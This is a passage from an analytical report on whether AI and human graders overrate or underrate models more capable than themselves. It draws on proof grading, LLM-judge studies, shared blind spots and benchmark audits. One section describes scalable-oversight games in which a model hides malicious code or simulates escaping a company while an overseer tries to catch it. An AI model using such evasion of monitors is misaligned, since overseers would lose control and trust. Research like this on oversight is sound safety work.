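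GPT-5.5-xhigh also rejected 95 valid proofs. It was too strict in 94 of these cases, for example treating a conventional omission as a serious gap. On the 94 proofs held out for testing, it rejected 36.8% of the valid ones and accepted 20.0% of the invalid ones, so false rejection was now the larger error. AI graders therefore commonly lean toward acceptance, but a strict enough grader can lose this bias even when it can understand every proof.

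### Does the error fade as the model pulls ahead?

These mechanisms still work once a model passes its grader's level. A stronger model writes at least as well, its mistakes are harder to notice, and developers may still train it on approval. But if the tasks stay the same, it produces fewer wrong outputs that graders could accept.

In a hypothetical example, a weak model is right 20% of the time and graders accept 10% of its mistakes, which adds 8 percentage points to its score. A model near the graders' level is right half the time and graders accept 40% of its mistakes, which adds 20 points. A model far above the graders is right 95% of the time, so accepting even 80% of its mistakes adds only 4 points. In this example, scores are most inflated near the graders' level, although graders miss a larger share of mistakes as the model improves. If assessors gave the strongest model tasks that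 it got right only half the time, accepting 80% of its mistakes would add 40 points.

None of the human studies varied the capability gap widely, so they can't show where the peak lies. In Wen and colleagues' study, correctness hardly changed while false acceptance rose by 18 to 24 points, which is evidence that training can change graders' error rate when the gap on the task stays about the same. Si and colleagues tested ideas from a single AI system, and those ideas turned out no better than the experts'.

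The proof benchmark comes closest to varying the gap, because graders of very different ability marked the same proofs. On a subset of 91 proofs for 31 doctoral-level problems, models that were better at writing proofs were also better at rejecting invalid ones, with a rank correlation of 0.78. They also tended to accept fewer valid proofs, but that correlation was weaker (−0.49) and, with only 11 graders, could be chance. The weakest prover, gpt-oss-120b, solved fewer than 6% of these problems itself, yet it accepted about 96% of the valid proofs and rejected only about a third of the invalid ones for a sound reason. At least for this grader, being unable to produce the work led it to accept too many proofs, even ones well beyond its own ability.

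## Why might graders fail to recognize good work from a model far above them?

A grader who has already worked out her own answer may mark a different answer wrong, even if it is better than hers. She may also take an unfamiliar method for a mistake, fail to follow an answer that skips steps, or use a rubric that gives no credit for what the model did.

### Marking by comparison

Suppose a test has 20 questions, ordered from easiest to hardest. The grader can answer only the first 12 correctly, and each model also answers correctly up to its own limit. The grader marks a model's answer right when it matches her own. When she and the model are both wrong, they give the same wrong answer half the time.

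| Model's right answers | Right answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted | Score out of 20 | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 of 8 | 4 of 12 | 12 | +4 |
| 12 | 0 of 12 | 4 of 8 | 16 | +4 |
| 16 | 4 of 16 | 2 of 4 | 14 | −2 |
| 20 | 8 of 20 | none to accept | 12 | −8 |

The score rises until the model reaches the grader's level, then falls. A perfect model gets the same 12 marks as a model that answered only 8 questions correctly. The false rejection rate climbs from zero to 40%, because every question the model gets right beyond the twelfth is one the grader gets wrong. The rate could exceed 40% only if assessors chose harder questions, so that the grader got more of them wrong.

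Few graders mark purely by matching answers to a key, and no two people find exactly the same questions hard. But Kim and colleagues found much the same pattern when AI judges used their own answers as the key, and a mistake in a written answer key also causes a correct answer to be marked wrong. It is still unclear whether a person who sees a better answer will drop her own.

### People who graded better students

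In an interview for SmartPlanet's *Q&A*, the psychologist David Dunning described experiments on how well people judge others' work. His team tested people on logical reasoning, then showed them tests other students had completed and asked how many answers each student had got right. People judged poor performers accurately, such as a student with 4 right out of 20, but on average they thought a student with a perfect 20 had got only 12 or 13. Offering up to $50 for correct estimates did not help, so carelessness is an unlikely explanation.

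Dunning's explanation is that people see an answer that differs from theirs and conclude that it is wrong. Graders who marked purely by matching would give a perfect paper their own score, so a 12 or 13 would come from graders who were right on about 60–65% of the questions. In the interview, he doesn't report the graders' own scores or how many people took part. In a later review, *On Identifying Human Capital* (Dunning, 2015), he calls this the problem of the "flawed evaluator" and concludes that most people fail to recognize genius in others. He also warns against relying on the wisdom of crowds when too few people can identify the best idea. In that case, a panel of graders who share a mistake would outvote the one member who was right.

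*Unskilled and Unaware of It* (Kruger and Dunning, 1999) reports an older and better documented experiment on how accurately people grade. Kruger and Dunning gave Cornell students a grammar test. Four to six weeks later they invited back 17 students from the bottom quarter and 19 from the top quarter, and asked them to grade five tests by other students. The correlation between the grades and the true scores averaged 0.37 for the weak students and 0.66 for the strong ones. The weak students were off by about three and a half questions per test, and the strong ones by fewer than two. The experiment did not measure the direction of these errors, so the weak students could have been too harsh, too generous or both.

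After grading, the strong students raised their estimates of their own rank on the test by about ten percentile points, closer to their actual rank. The weak students did not significantly change their estimates, even though they had seen several tests better than their own. *The Dunning–Kruger Effect* (Dunning, 2011) cites a similar result with medical students who watched videos of other students interviewing patients. The best students then rated themselves more accurately, but the worst did not change their ratings.

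A grader can also be systematically wrong and still confident. Dunning reanalysed answers to a ten-question logic test in which people decide which cards to turn over to check a rule. Eight people applied the same mistaken method to every question and got all ten wrong. On average, they thought they had got 8.3 right, while the 28 people with perfect scores estimated 8.9. If one of the eight had graded a perfect paper against her own answers, she would have given it zero, with almost as much confidence as a grader who knew the correct answers.

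### Does the statistical criticism apply?

The Dunning–Kruger effect usually refers to poor performers overrating themselves. Critics say much of it is a statistical artifact. Fortune (2023) explains that students in the bottom quarter beat only 12.5% of their peers on average, so nearly any guess about their own rank will be too high. In the 1999 study, they guessed that they beat 62%. More generally, when people's estimates are only loosely related to their scores, the lowest scorers tend to overestimate and the highest to underestimate, a pattern called regression to the mean.

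Dunning replies that correcting for measurement error in the test barely reduced the overestimates. He adds in Powell's interview *David Dunning* (2024) that critics tend to focus on the first two of the 1999 paper's four studies.

Whether or not the criticism is right about self-assessment, it does little to undermine the grading experiment. The experiment compared how two groups graded other people's tests, whereas the artifact comes from comparing a person's score with her estimate of that same score. A more ordinary weakness is that the experiment was small, with 36 graders, and the difference in correlations only just reached statistical significance.

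Random guessing could more easily explain the finding about perfect papers, because an estimate of a perfect score can only be too low. Guessing would therefore lower the estimates even if nobody compared answers. But it should also have raised the estimates for the student with 4 out of 20, and Dunning says people got that student right. Pure noise is therefore an unlikely explanation, though ruling it out would require the full data.

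### Graders with no answer of their own

Ignorance can lead people to accept claims rather than reject them. In a talk published as *Why Do Fools Think They Are Wise?* (Patton and Dunning, 2026), Dunning described an experiment with scientific headlines. One group judged whether a statement was true, for example that pure alcohol contains more calories than fat, and another group judged its reverse. Without bias, the shares who answered "true" would average 50% across the two versions, but for most pairs the average was well above that. People who knew more about science were somewhat better at spotting true statements, but their main advantage was in rejecting false ones.

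This seems to conflict with the logic experiments, where people rejected right answers. The difference may be that people taking a logic test commit to an answer before they see anyone else's. Few readers of a headline about the calories in alcohol have already worked out an answer that contradicts it, so they tend to believe it. This may also explain why the weak AI grader accepted too many proofs, since it could solve few of the problems itself. But nobody has tested the explanation directly by having only some graders solve a problem before they mark it.

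If this explanation is correct, false rejection should be most common among graders who know enough to hold a firm opinion but not enough to hold the right one. Experts on a hard problem are often in that position. Dunning says in Nautilus' *Why We Think We Know More Than We Do* (2026) that experts are better than novices at telling when they are right, but more confident than novices when they are wrong.

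### A move that looked like a mistake

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by Google DeepMind, played five games of Go against Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. On move 37 of the second game it placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, higher than professionals would normally play in that position. A professional commentator called the move very strange, and his co-host thought it was a mistake. AlphaGo's model of human play estimated a chance of about one in 10,000 that a person would choose it.

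Fan Hui, a professional whom AlphaGo had beaten a few months earlier, also said that no human would play the move. But he came to admire it before the game was over, as he studied how the stone worked with those around it. AlphaGo went on to win, and many players began to study the move as a new idea.

AlphaGo's win is good evidence that it was stronger than its critics, but weaker evidence that move 37 was good, since a player can win despite a bad move. The experts also had reason to be suspicious of odd moves. Three days later, in the fourth game, AlphaGo responded badly to a surprising move by Lee, then played several moves that the commentators correctly judged to be blunders, and lost. A grader who had learned from move 37 to trust strange moves would have misjudged them.

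### Novel work in science

Scientists who review each other's work often have to judge unfamiliar methods. *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) found that reviewers in a competition for medical research grants gave lower scores to highly novel proposals. Each of the 142 reviewers scored 15 randomly assigned proposals out of 150, which gave 2,130 evaluations. A proposal counted as more novel when it combined medical subject terms that had not appeared together in earlier literature.

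A low score is a false rejection only if the proposal was good, and novel projects may well fail more often. The study also found that reviewers gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own field. If reviewers scored proposals low mainly because they didn't understand them, the lowest scores should have gone to the proposals furthest from their field. Perhaps specialists saw more of the flaws, which would fit Dunning's finding that knowledge mainly helps people reject what is false.

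*Bias against novelty in science* (Wang, Veugelers and Stephan, 2017) tracked citations to papers published in 2001. It classed a paper as novel if it cited a pair of journals that no earlier paper had cited together. Highly novel papers were more likely than others to be among the most cited 1% after 15 years, but not in the first few years. They also tended to appear in journals with lower impact factors, which measure how often other papers cite a journal's recent articles. Early readers seem to have undervalued some of this work. Citations reflect other scientists' judgment rather than ground truth, but that judgment changed as people had time to use the results.

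*Is novel research worth doing?* (Teplitskiy, Peng and colleagues, 2022) found no penalty for novelty among 20,538 submissions to *Cell* and *Cell Reports* and 6,785 submissions to 47 physics journals. It too measured novelty by unusual combinations of journals in the reference list. The journals accepted the most novel fifth of submissions at a rate 6.5 percentage points higher than the least novel fifth. They also accepted the fifth with the most conventional references at a rate 16.3 points higher than the fifth with the least conventional, so a new idea did best when its authors tied it to familiar work.

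The studies don't necessarily contradict each other. A grant reviewer has to predict whether an idea will work, while a journal reviewer can see the results. Authors with weak novel work may also have chosen not to submit it to *Cell*. The journal findings are somewhat reassuring for AI grading, since reviewers and editors did not generally mark work down for being unusual. But the authors were the reviewers' peers and wrote to persuade them. An odd reference list is also very different from a solution that no reviewer could have thought of, so neither the penalty nor its absence is strong evidence about grading across a very large capability gap.

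### Answers that don't fit the marking

A grader may understand a method and still reject an answer because it leaves out steps she needs. A strong solver can see at once that one line follows from another, but a grader who can't see it has to reconstruct the argument or guess. If her instructions are to pass only fully justified work, she will fail some correct answers.

In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a language model on grade-school mathematics problems and rewarded it only for getting the right final answer. The model got better at the problems, but people who checked its solutions under a time limit became less accurate. A model's work can therefore become harder to grade as the model improves, even on grade-school problems. The drop in overall accuracy doesn't show that graders rejected more correct solutions,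 because some of their extra mistakes could have been accepting wrong ones.

A rubric can cause false rejections even when the grader understands the whole answer. Suppose assessors ask for a plan to shorten a hospital's waiting times, and the rubric gives points for more staff, longer opening hours and a better booking system. A model works out that half the appointments are unnecessary and explains how to identify them. Its plan might work better than all three measures together, yet a grader who keeps to the rubric would have to give it no points, even if she could see that it was good.

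People who write a rubric can't easily tell what is missing from it. Dunning and a colleague gave people Boggle puzzles, in which players look for words in a grid of letters, and then asked how well they had done. The puzzles contained different numbers of words, but people's ratings took no account of how many they had missed until the researchers told them the number. Someone who lists the acceptable answers to an open question has the same difficulty, and a model far more capable than she is is more likely to find answers she left out.

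### When checking is easier than producing

A grader can often judge a model's work without anything like the model's ability, although the explanations above assume she can't. For example, a person may have to try many candidates to find two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051, but checking the answer 83 × 97 takes one multiplication. The grader doesn't need to know how the model found the numbers, so an unfamiliar method can't mislead her, and she can reject a wrong answer as quickly as she can confirm a right one. For tasks like this, both error rates stay near zero however large the capability gap grows.

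How much easier it is to check an answer than to produce it depends on what the answer claims. A grader can confirm that 8,051 is not prime by multiplying 83 by 97. A claim that a plan is the *best* one available is harder to check, because the grader would have to rule out every alternative. Choosing a move in Go involves such a claim, which is why commentators could not judge AlphaGo's move 37 by looking at the board for a minute.

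Dunning draws a similar line between tasks, telling Nautilus that the problem is worst where the skill of doing something overlaps with the skill of judging it. The two skills are almost the same in logic, so a person who reasons badly also judges reasoning badly, but a bad golfer can still see the ball land in the trees. Dunning also thought he was a fairly good cellist until he heard a recording by Jacqueline du Pré and knew at once that she could do things he hadn't known were possible. He recognized her skill despite the huge gap between them, which suggests that graders don't always fail to recognize work far above their level.

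Where the two skills overlap, a grader can sometimes learn enough to judge. In Kruger and Dunning's card experiment, students took a test, and half of them then received about ten minutes of training in how to solve the card problems. All the students then marked their own answers. In the bottom quarter of scorers, the trained students marked 9.3 of 10 answers correctly, against 3.5 for the untrained, which made them almost as accurate as the best students. However, the method was simple enough to fit in a short training packet, and someone who already understood it had written the packet.

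Chess is a harder test, because the program was far stronger than the people learning from it. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, searched AlphaZero, which had learned chess by playing against itself, for patterns that guided its play but were uncommon in human games. They gave four top grandmasters positions based on these patterns, showed them AlphaZero's moves, and then tested them on new positions. All four did better than before. People could therefore learn some of AlphaZero's chess knowledge, even though they had not discovered it in centuries of play.

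Four players are too few to show how much such teaching helps. The researchers also kept only the patterns they could teach to another chess program, so they did not test whether players could learn the others. It took a research project to prepare lessons for some of the best players alive. An assessor who marks hundreds of outputs a week has no such lesson for each one unless the model supplies it.

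A developer can train a model to write solutions that people can check more accurately. In a second part of their study, Kirchner and colleagues rewarded their model for correct solutions that a smaller, weaker AI checker could also recognize as correct. They also trained the model to write convincing wrong solutions, so that the checker would learn to detect them. As training went on, people became more accurate at checking the solutions that were meant to be correct. However, the model's own accuracy improved less than it did when training rewarded only the final answer.

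An expert may still wrongly reject a good long research plan if no short check can show whether it would work and nobody carries it out, especially if she has a firm view of how she would do the research herself.

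## What do experiments find when the gap between model and grader is varied?

In *Variation in Verification*, 15 language models acted as both solvers and graders. Fourteen were open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and the other was OpenAI's GPT-4o. Each model graded the work of all 15, so the grader was sometimes much weaker than the solver and sometimes much stronger.

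The test used 2,347 mathematics problems (from grade-school exercises to olympiad questions), 1,196 multiple-choice questions on college subjects, and 901 language-reasoning problems, many of which ask what follows from a short text. Each solver tried every problem 64 times, and the researchers took eight of those attempts, four right and four wrong where possible. The grader saw the problem and one attempt, but no answer key, then wrote out its reasoning and gave a verdict. The researchers had the answers, so they could measure false acceptance and false rejection separately for every pairing of solver and grader.

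An attempt counted as right if its final answer was right. If a grader rejected a lucky but correct answer because its reasoning was bad, that counted as a false rejection, so the measured false rejection rates may be somewhat too high.

### Harder problems raise false rejection

The researchers rated each problem by how often the models solved it, then sorted the problems into four groups from hardest to easiest. Graders rejected more right answers on harder problems in all three subjects, but difficulty had no consistent effect on how many wrong answers they accepted. For two versions of the model Qwen3 that reason at length before giving a verdict, however, both error rates rose with difficulty.

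A large part of the cause was that the graders tended to work out their own answer and compare the response with it, as in Dunning's account of human graders, even though the instructions only asked them to evaluate the response. Their own answers were wrong more often on harder problems. The researchers had another model, GPT-4.1-mini, read GPT-4o's grading notes alongside the correct answer. On the hard problems, it found a mistake in GPT-4o's own solution for 39.1% of the right answers that GPT-4o had rejected. The other 61% must have some other cause or involve mistakes that GPT-4.1-mini missed.

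A grader that marks answers by comparing them with its own can do worse than chance. Suppose a logic question has three options and the grader always picks a wrong one. It then rejects every right answer and accepts about half of the wrong ones, because a solver who is also wrong will pick the same option about half the time. Its accuracy is 0% on right answers and about 50% on wrong ones, which averages to about 25%, compared with 50% for random guessing. The researchers think this is why graders did worse than chance on the hardest language-reasoning problems. The effect was absent in mathematics, where two wrong answers are much less likely to match.

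### Stronger solvers raise false acceptance

Graders missed a much larger share of a solver's mistakes when the solver was stronger. In mathematics, the grader Qwen2.5-72B accepted 32% of the wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B and 83% of those by the stronger Qwen3-32B. Nearly all the graders showed the same trend in all three subjects, and it also appeared with the two reasoning models and with a much larger grader, Qwen3-235B.

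Weak solvers made errors that were easy to spot, such as contradicting themselves, getting basic arithmetic wrong or stopping before giving an answer. GPT-4.1-mini checked 98,782 wrong solutions for these surface errors and found them less often the stronger the solver was. A strong solver might overlook one case early on, then reason consistently from there to a wrong answer.

Graders accepted correct answers from stronger solvers slightly more often than correct answers from weaker ones. They accepted over 70% of correct answers in most solver-grader pairings, and nearly 100% from the strongest solvers. This is evidence against the claim that graders reject good work because it comes from a much more capable model.

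However, the comparison covered only problems that every solver answered correctly at least once in 64 attempts. This kept the comparison fair, because the strong solvers' right answers would otherwise have come from harder problems. But it also excluded problems that only the strong solvers could solve, where a weak grader seems most likely to reject a right answer.

### Would a better grader help?

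Models that solved more problems were generally better graders. On medium-difficulty problems, grading accuracy rose almost linearly with the grader's own success rate, but on hard mathematics problems it levelled off. In one group of hard mathematics problems, Qwen3-32B could solve about 60% and Qwen2.5-72B about 40%, yet both graded with about 70% accuracy, with right and wrong solutions weighted equally.

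Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both solved nearly all of the easiest problems, but their grading accuracy on those problems differed by about 10 percentage points. A grader that can solve a problem may still miss a subtle mistake in a solution it didn't write.

The researchers also used graders as filters, keeping only the solutions that the grader passed and measuring how many were right. On 181 fairly easy mathematics problems, filtering with GPT-4o cut the difference in accuracy between Gemma2-9B and Gemma2-27B from 10.3 to 2.5 percentage points. For the strongest solvers, filtering raised accuracy by at most 10 points, and GPT-4o did little better than the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B because both missed most of the mistakes. A pass from either grader was therefore only weak evidence that a strong model's solution was right.

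### What the measured rates do to the score

We can put the two false acceptance rates for Qwen2.5-72B into the bias formula if we assume a false rejection rate of 5%. The balance point is then 0.32/0.37 ≈ 0.86 at *a* = 0.32 and 0.83/0.88 ≈ 0.94 at *a* = 0.83. The table shows the score a model would get at each rate.

| True success rate | Score if *a* = 0.32 | Bias (points) | Score if *a* = 0.83 | Bias (points) |
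|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 63.5% | +13.5 | 89.0% | +39.0 |
| 80% | 82.4% | +2.4 | 92.6% | +12.6 |
| 90% | 88.7% | −1.3 | 93.8% | +3.8 |
| 98% | 93.7% | −4.3 | 94.8% | −3.2 |

The grader underrates a model whose mistakes are that hard to spot only when the model is right more than 94% of the time, and then by no more than 5 points. The larger problem is that the score hardly depends on the model's true success rate, rising by less than 6 points as that rate goes from 50% to 98%.

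Assuming a false rejection rate other than 5% would change these numbers but not the direction of the change, unless false rejection also rises. False rejection would have to rise from 5% to about 13% to keep the balance point at 0.86 while false acceptance went from 32% to 83%. In the experiment, false rejection fell slightly as solvers became stronger.

These results separate two changes that the argument for a drift towards false reassurance treats as a single widening of the capability gap. When a stronger model does the same tasks, graders accept more of its wrong work but don't reject more of its right work. False rejection rises when the tasks become harder, but harder tasks usually also make the model wrong more often, which pushes its score up relative to its true success rate. Even if harder tasks raised false rejection to 40%, the balance point at *a* = 0.83 would be about 0.67,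 so the score would be too low only if the model solved more than about two thirds of them.

The prediction of false reassurance therefore depends on tasks that are hard for the grader but easy for the model.

### Questions the grader cannot answer

In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) separated questions an AI judge could answer from those it could not. Financial professionals wrote 160 questions on business and finance, with full answers, and the researchers added 40 questions on mathematics and reasoning from an existing benchmark. Six models answered all 200. Three people marked each of the 1,200 answers, and the researchers dropped the 14% without a clear verdict. They then had five of the six models judge the rest.

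The table gives each judge's agreement with the human verdicts as Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for complete agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. A reference is a correct answer written by a person.

| Judge | Questions it could answer, no reference | Questions it could not answer, no reference | Questions it could not answer, with reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.16 | 0.81 |
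| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 | 0.13 | 0.69 |
| Phi 4 | 0.48 | 0.03 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.56 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.65 |

On questions that were beyond them, four of the five judges did much worse, and Phi 4 did little better than chance. Like the coin-tosser, a judge with a kappa of zero would overrate weak models and underrate strong ones. But kappa doesn't show whether the judge passes most answers or fails most. If such a judge passed 90% of answers, it would underrate only models that are right more than 90% of the time.

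Another part of the study tests more directly why graders reject right answers. The researchers made the final answer in the references wrong but kept the style. Graders given these references accepted few wrong answers but rejected many right ones. References taken from unrelated questions did not have this effect, so the cause was having a specific wrong answer to compare with, not irrelevant text in the instructions.

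This supports the idea that a grader committed to a wrong answer will reject a better one. However, the wrong answer was supplied as a reference, and a judge may trust a reference more than an answer it worked out itself. Even so, the judges sometimes noticed that the reference was wrong and overruled it.

### The limits of an answer key

Krumdick and colleagues recommend giving judges a verified reference answer. The small Qwen 2.5 7B agreed with people more closely with a reference than GPT-4o did without one. Human-checked answers from GPT-4o worked nearly as well as references written by people. The checking matters because 15 of the 40 answers that GPT-4 had supplied for the older benchmark were wrong or rested on invalid reasoning.

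A judge may also fail to follow the reference answer. Dongryeol Lee and colleagues (2026) swapped reference answers for wrong ones that conflicted with what the judge models had learned in training, and the scores became unreliable. If judges also disregard correct references when their own answers are wrong, references will help least on the questions where judges most need them.

References can also do harm when a task has many good answers. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) reports that on 500 pairs of answers, a judge's accuracy, with right and wrong answers weighted equally, rose from 0.645 to 0.919 when it had the reference, partly because a correct answer repeated the reference. On 310 summaries, where many different wordings are acceptable, a reference led the judge to fault correct sentences more often. This increase was statistically significant under one way of scoring (*p*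 = 0.047) but not under another (*p* = 0.133), so the evidence that references do harm is weaker than the evidence that they help.

A plan or a research design is more like a summary than a finance question, so grading it against an answer key could cause the same false rejections as the rubric for hospital waiting times did. And if a model is far ahead of every available expert, possibly nobody could write or check the key.

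### Graders that share the model's mistakes

An AI judge that shares a model's false belief will accept the resulting mistake, however capable the judge is. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) measured how similar models' mistakes are and whether judges favour models that resemble them.

Simple agreement would be misleading. Two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on about 81% of questions by chance. Goel and colleagues therefore subtract the agreement expected from two unrelated models with the same accuracies:

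similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement)/(1 − expected agreement)

The measure is zero for models that agree no more than unrelated models would, and higher for models that make the same mistakes. It counts two wrong answers as agreement only if they are the same, and it accounts for the probability each model assigns to each option.

Nine judges graded free-text answers to 8,707 questions from a set of 39 models, without an answer key. The researchers also gave the models the same questions in multiple-choice form to measure their true accuracy. The judge Qwen2.5-72B passed 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On the multiple-choice version, Llama-3.1-70B got 51% right and Qwen2.5-7B got 41%. The judge therefore ranked the two models in the wrong order, though the differences don't measure its bias exactly because the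 two formats aren't equally hard.

Every judge gave higher scores to models whose mistakes were more like the judge's own. This was partly because those models were more accurate, but the link remained when the researchers controlled for accuracy, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.65. The link tended to be weaker for the larger judges.

In *Variation in Verification*, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 83% of the wrong answers from Qwen3-32B, a strong solver from the same developer. Shared blind spots may explain some of this, although other developers' models also missed more mistakes by stronger solvers.

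Using a more capable judge may not solve the problem. Goel and colleagues studied more than 100 open models and found that, among models at the same capability level, those from different developers made more similar mistakes as that level rose. If this trend continues, assessors who upgrade their AI judge whenever the model improves could keep the capability gap small and still accept a lot of wrong work. Human experts may share fewer of a model's mistakes, but the study didn't test them.

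### Newer judges

Studies from 2026 disagree about how much newer judges' errors overlap. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 92 wrong verdicts by a specialized judging model on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations. Three language models gave the same wrong verdict 55.8% of the time, compared with 27.5% if their errors had been independent. Across several datasets, the specialized model was confident and wrong in 84 cases, and the median verdict of the three language models matched its error in 82 of them. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on graders used in training, cites a finding that nine leading judges were worth only about two independent votes.

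By contrast, *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) found that the errors of Gemini-3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 overlapped by 16.1% on research tasks and 20.6% on coding tasks. Whether these figures are low depends on how often each judge was wrong. If overlap means the share of items both judges got wrong, out of those at least one got wrong, two judges with independent errors would overlap by about 5% if each was wrong on 10% of the items, and by about 18% if each was wrong on 30%.

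The same study found that these judges sometimes treated partial evidence as fully meeting a requirement, which leads to false acceptance, and sometimes added requirements that were not in the rubric, which leads to false rejection. On coding tasks, GPT-5.4 often added requirements, for instance by treating optional conditions as compulsory. Of two judges with similar overall quality, one could therefore score a model too high and the other could score the same model too low.

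*Checking the Checkers* gives an extreme example of how much the choice of grader matters. On a set of competition mathematics problems, one general AI judge accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones, so its balance point was about 0.67. A specialized grader, AceMath-7B-RM, accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of right ones. Its balance point was about 0.05, so it would underrate almost any model that could do the task at all. However, researchers made the wrong answers in AceMath's test by corrupting right ones, and these may be easier to catch than a model's natural mistakes.

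*Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) checked an automatic grader of written proofs against GPT-5.4 and inspected the 17 cases where they disagreed. The automatic grader was wrong in 13. It accepted ten proofs that left out an important step and rejected three valid ones, two of them because they reused a pattern of argument without spelling out the analogy. Inspecting only disagreements misses any mistake that both graders made, and the work on shared errors suggests there could be many.

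### Contests between overseers and stronger models

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) studied wider gaps by having models play games against each other. In each game, a "Guard" tries to catch or resist a "Houdini". In one, the Houdini hides a malicious function in a program and the Guard inspects the code. The researchers gave each model an Elo rating in each role, as in chess, and compared it with a rating of the model's general ability.

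"Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight" proposes that a player's skill at an oversight game has two plateaus. Skill stays flat until the model is capable enough to play, rises with general ability, and flattens again when no better play is possible. A simple counting game showed all three phases. The plateaus describe each player's skill, so they don't mean that oversight levels off as the gap widens. The chance that the Guard (the overseer) wins depends on the difference between its skill and that of the Houdini (the model trying to evade oversight), and it keeps falling as long as the Houdini's skill rises and the Guard's does not.

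Engels and colleagues estimated how often oversight would succeed if the overseen model's general rating were 400 points higher than the overseer's, with the best number of intermediate overseers between them. They estimated a success rate of 51.7% in a debate game, but only 13.5% in the party game Mafia, 10.0% in the hidden-code game and 9.4% in a simulated escape from a company. In debate, judges became more skilled as their general ability rose, while debaters' skill stayed about the same.

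These win rates can't be converted into rates of the two grading errors. A judge who picks the wrong side of a debate has both accepted a wrong answer and rejected a right one, and a Guard that flagged every program would catch every malicious one. In the hidden-code game, unlike in *Variation in Verification*, Guards found stronger models' working malicious code no harder to detect. Stronger models won more often because more of their malicious code worked. Stronger models' flaws may therefore be harder to spot in some kinds of work than in others.

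None of these experiments closely resembles a human expert grading a system far more capable than she is. The graders were all AI models, and in the two studies with the most detailed results, *Variation in Verification* and *No Free Labels*, none was newer than the Qwen3 models of 2025. Solvers and graders had also trained on similar text, so a strong solver's method was rarely unfamiliar to a weak grader. The researchers could measure grading errors only on questions with known answers, which excludes the discoveries that an expert would be most likely to mistake for errors.

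## Did benchmark audits find scores too high or too low?

Benchmark audits have found errors in both directions, but most auditors were in a position to find only one kind.

The experiments on AI graders relied on answer keys to establish which answers were right. People write these keys, and the test suites used in their place for programming, so both contain mistakes. The keys also stay the same while models keep improving. If the argument about the capability gap is correct, a benchmark should overrate weak models and underrate those that have nearly mastered it.

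### The ceiling set by a wrong key

If a share *e* of the answers in a benchmark's key are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly will be marked wrong on those questions and score 1 − *e*. A model can score higher only by giving some of the same wrong answers as the key.

The bias formula covers models that are less than perfect. If the key's mistakes fall evenly across easy and hard questions, the false rejection rate is *e*. A wrong answer passes only if it matches a mistake in the key. If *q* is the chance of a match when the key is wrong, the false acceptance rate is *eq*, and the balance point is

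*eq*/(*eq* + *e*) = *q*/(1 + *q*)

The balance point, the true success rate at which wrong keys neither raise nor lower a model's score on average, doesn't depend on the share of keys that are wrong, *e*. It depends only on *q*, the chance that a mistaken model gives the same wrong answer as the key. On a test with four options, where a mistaken model is equally likely to choose any of the three wrong ones, *q* is 1/3 and the balance point is 0.25. If the answer is a long number that a model would almost never match by chance, *q* and the balance point are both close to zero. Wrong keys then lower every model's score by about *e* times its true success rate. With *e* at 10%, a model that is right 20% of the time loses 2 points and one that is right 90% of the time loses 9.

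This kind of answer key therefore produces a growing underestimate, and never the early overestimate that the argument predicts. Test suites can produce an overestimate, because a faulty program can pass if the tests don't cover the fault.

### Bad code that passed

SWE-bench is a widely used test of programming ability. Each task comes from a real problem reported and fixed in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the report and the code from before the fix, and writes a change to the code, called a patch. Hidden tests check that the patch solves the problem and breaks nothing else. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the first version had many tests that could reject correct patches. In 2024 OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 of the tasks and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

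METR (2026), an organization that measures what AI models can do, checked whether patches that pass the tests are good enough to use. Four maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into a project, reviewed 296 patches by five AI models without being told who had written each patch. Most of these patches had passed the tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had accepted long before, and approved only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's approval rate by 0.68 to adjust for the maintainers' strictness.

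After this adjustment, the approval rates were still about 24 percentage points below the test scores. Roughly half of the passing patches would not have gone into the projects.

Only some of these were false acceptances. The maintainers rejected some patches for failing to fix the problem or breaking other code, but they rejected others for being verbose or ignoring the project's conventions. A working patch with only those stylistic faults is still correct by the benchmark's standard. The models also had only one attempt, whereas a human programmer would normally revise a patch after the first review, and METR does not claim that the models couldn't write acceptable patches.

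The choice of grader matters even more when METR converts the results into a time horizon, which is how long a person takes to do tasks that a model completes half the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was about 50 minutes based on the tests and about 8 minutes based on the maintainers' judgments.

In METR's data, this overestimate grew as models improved, because test scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than approval rates. It should have shrunk if the argument were right about test suites. But the evidence for growth is weak. The difference was not significant at the 5% level, and it fell to 4.1 points a year (standard error 12.1) when METR included only models that had been the best available at their release.

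### Good code that failed

By February 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI audited the benchmark to find out whether the models or the tasks were limiting progress. It chose the 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six experienced engineers reviewed each one.

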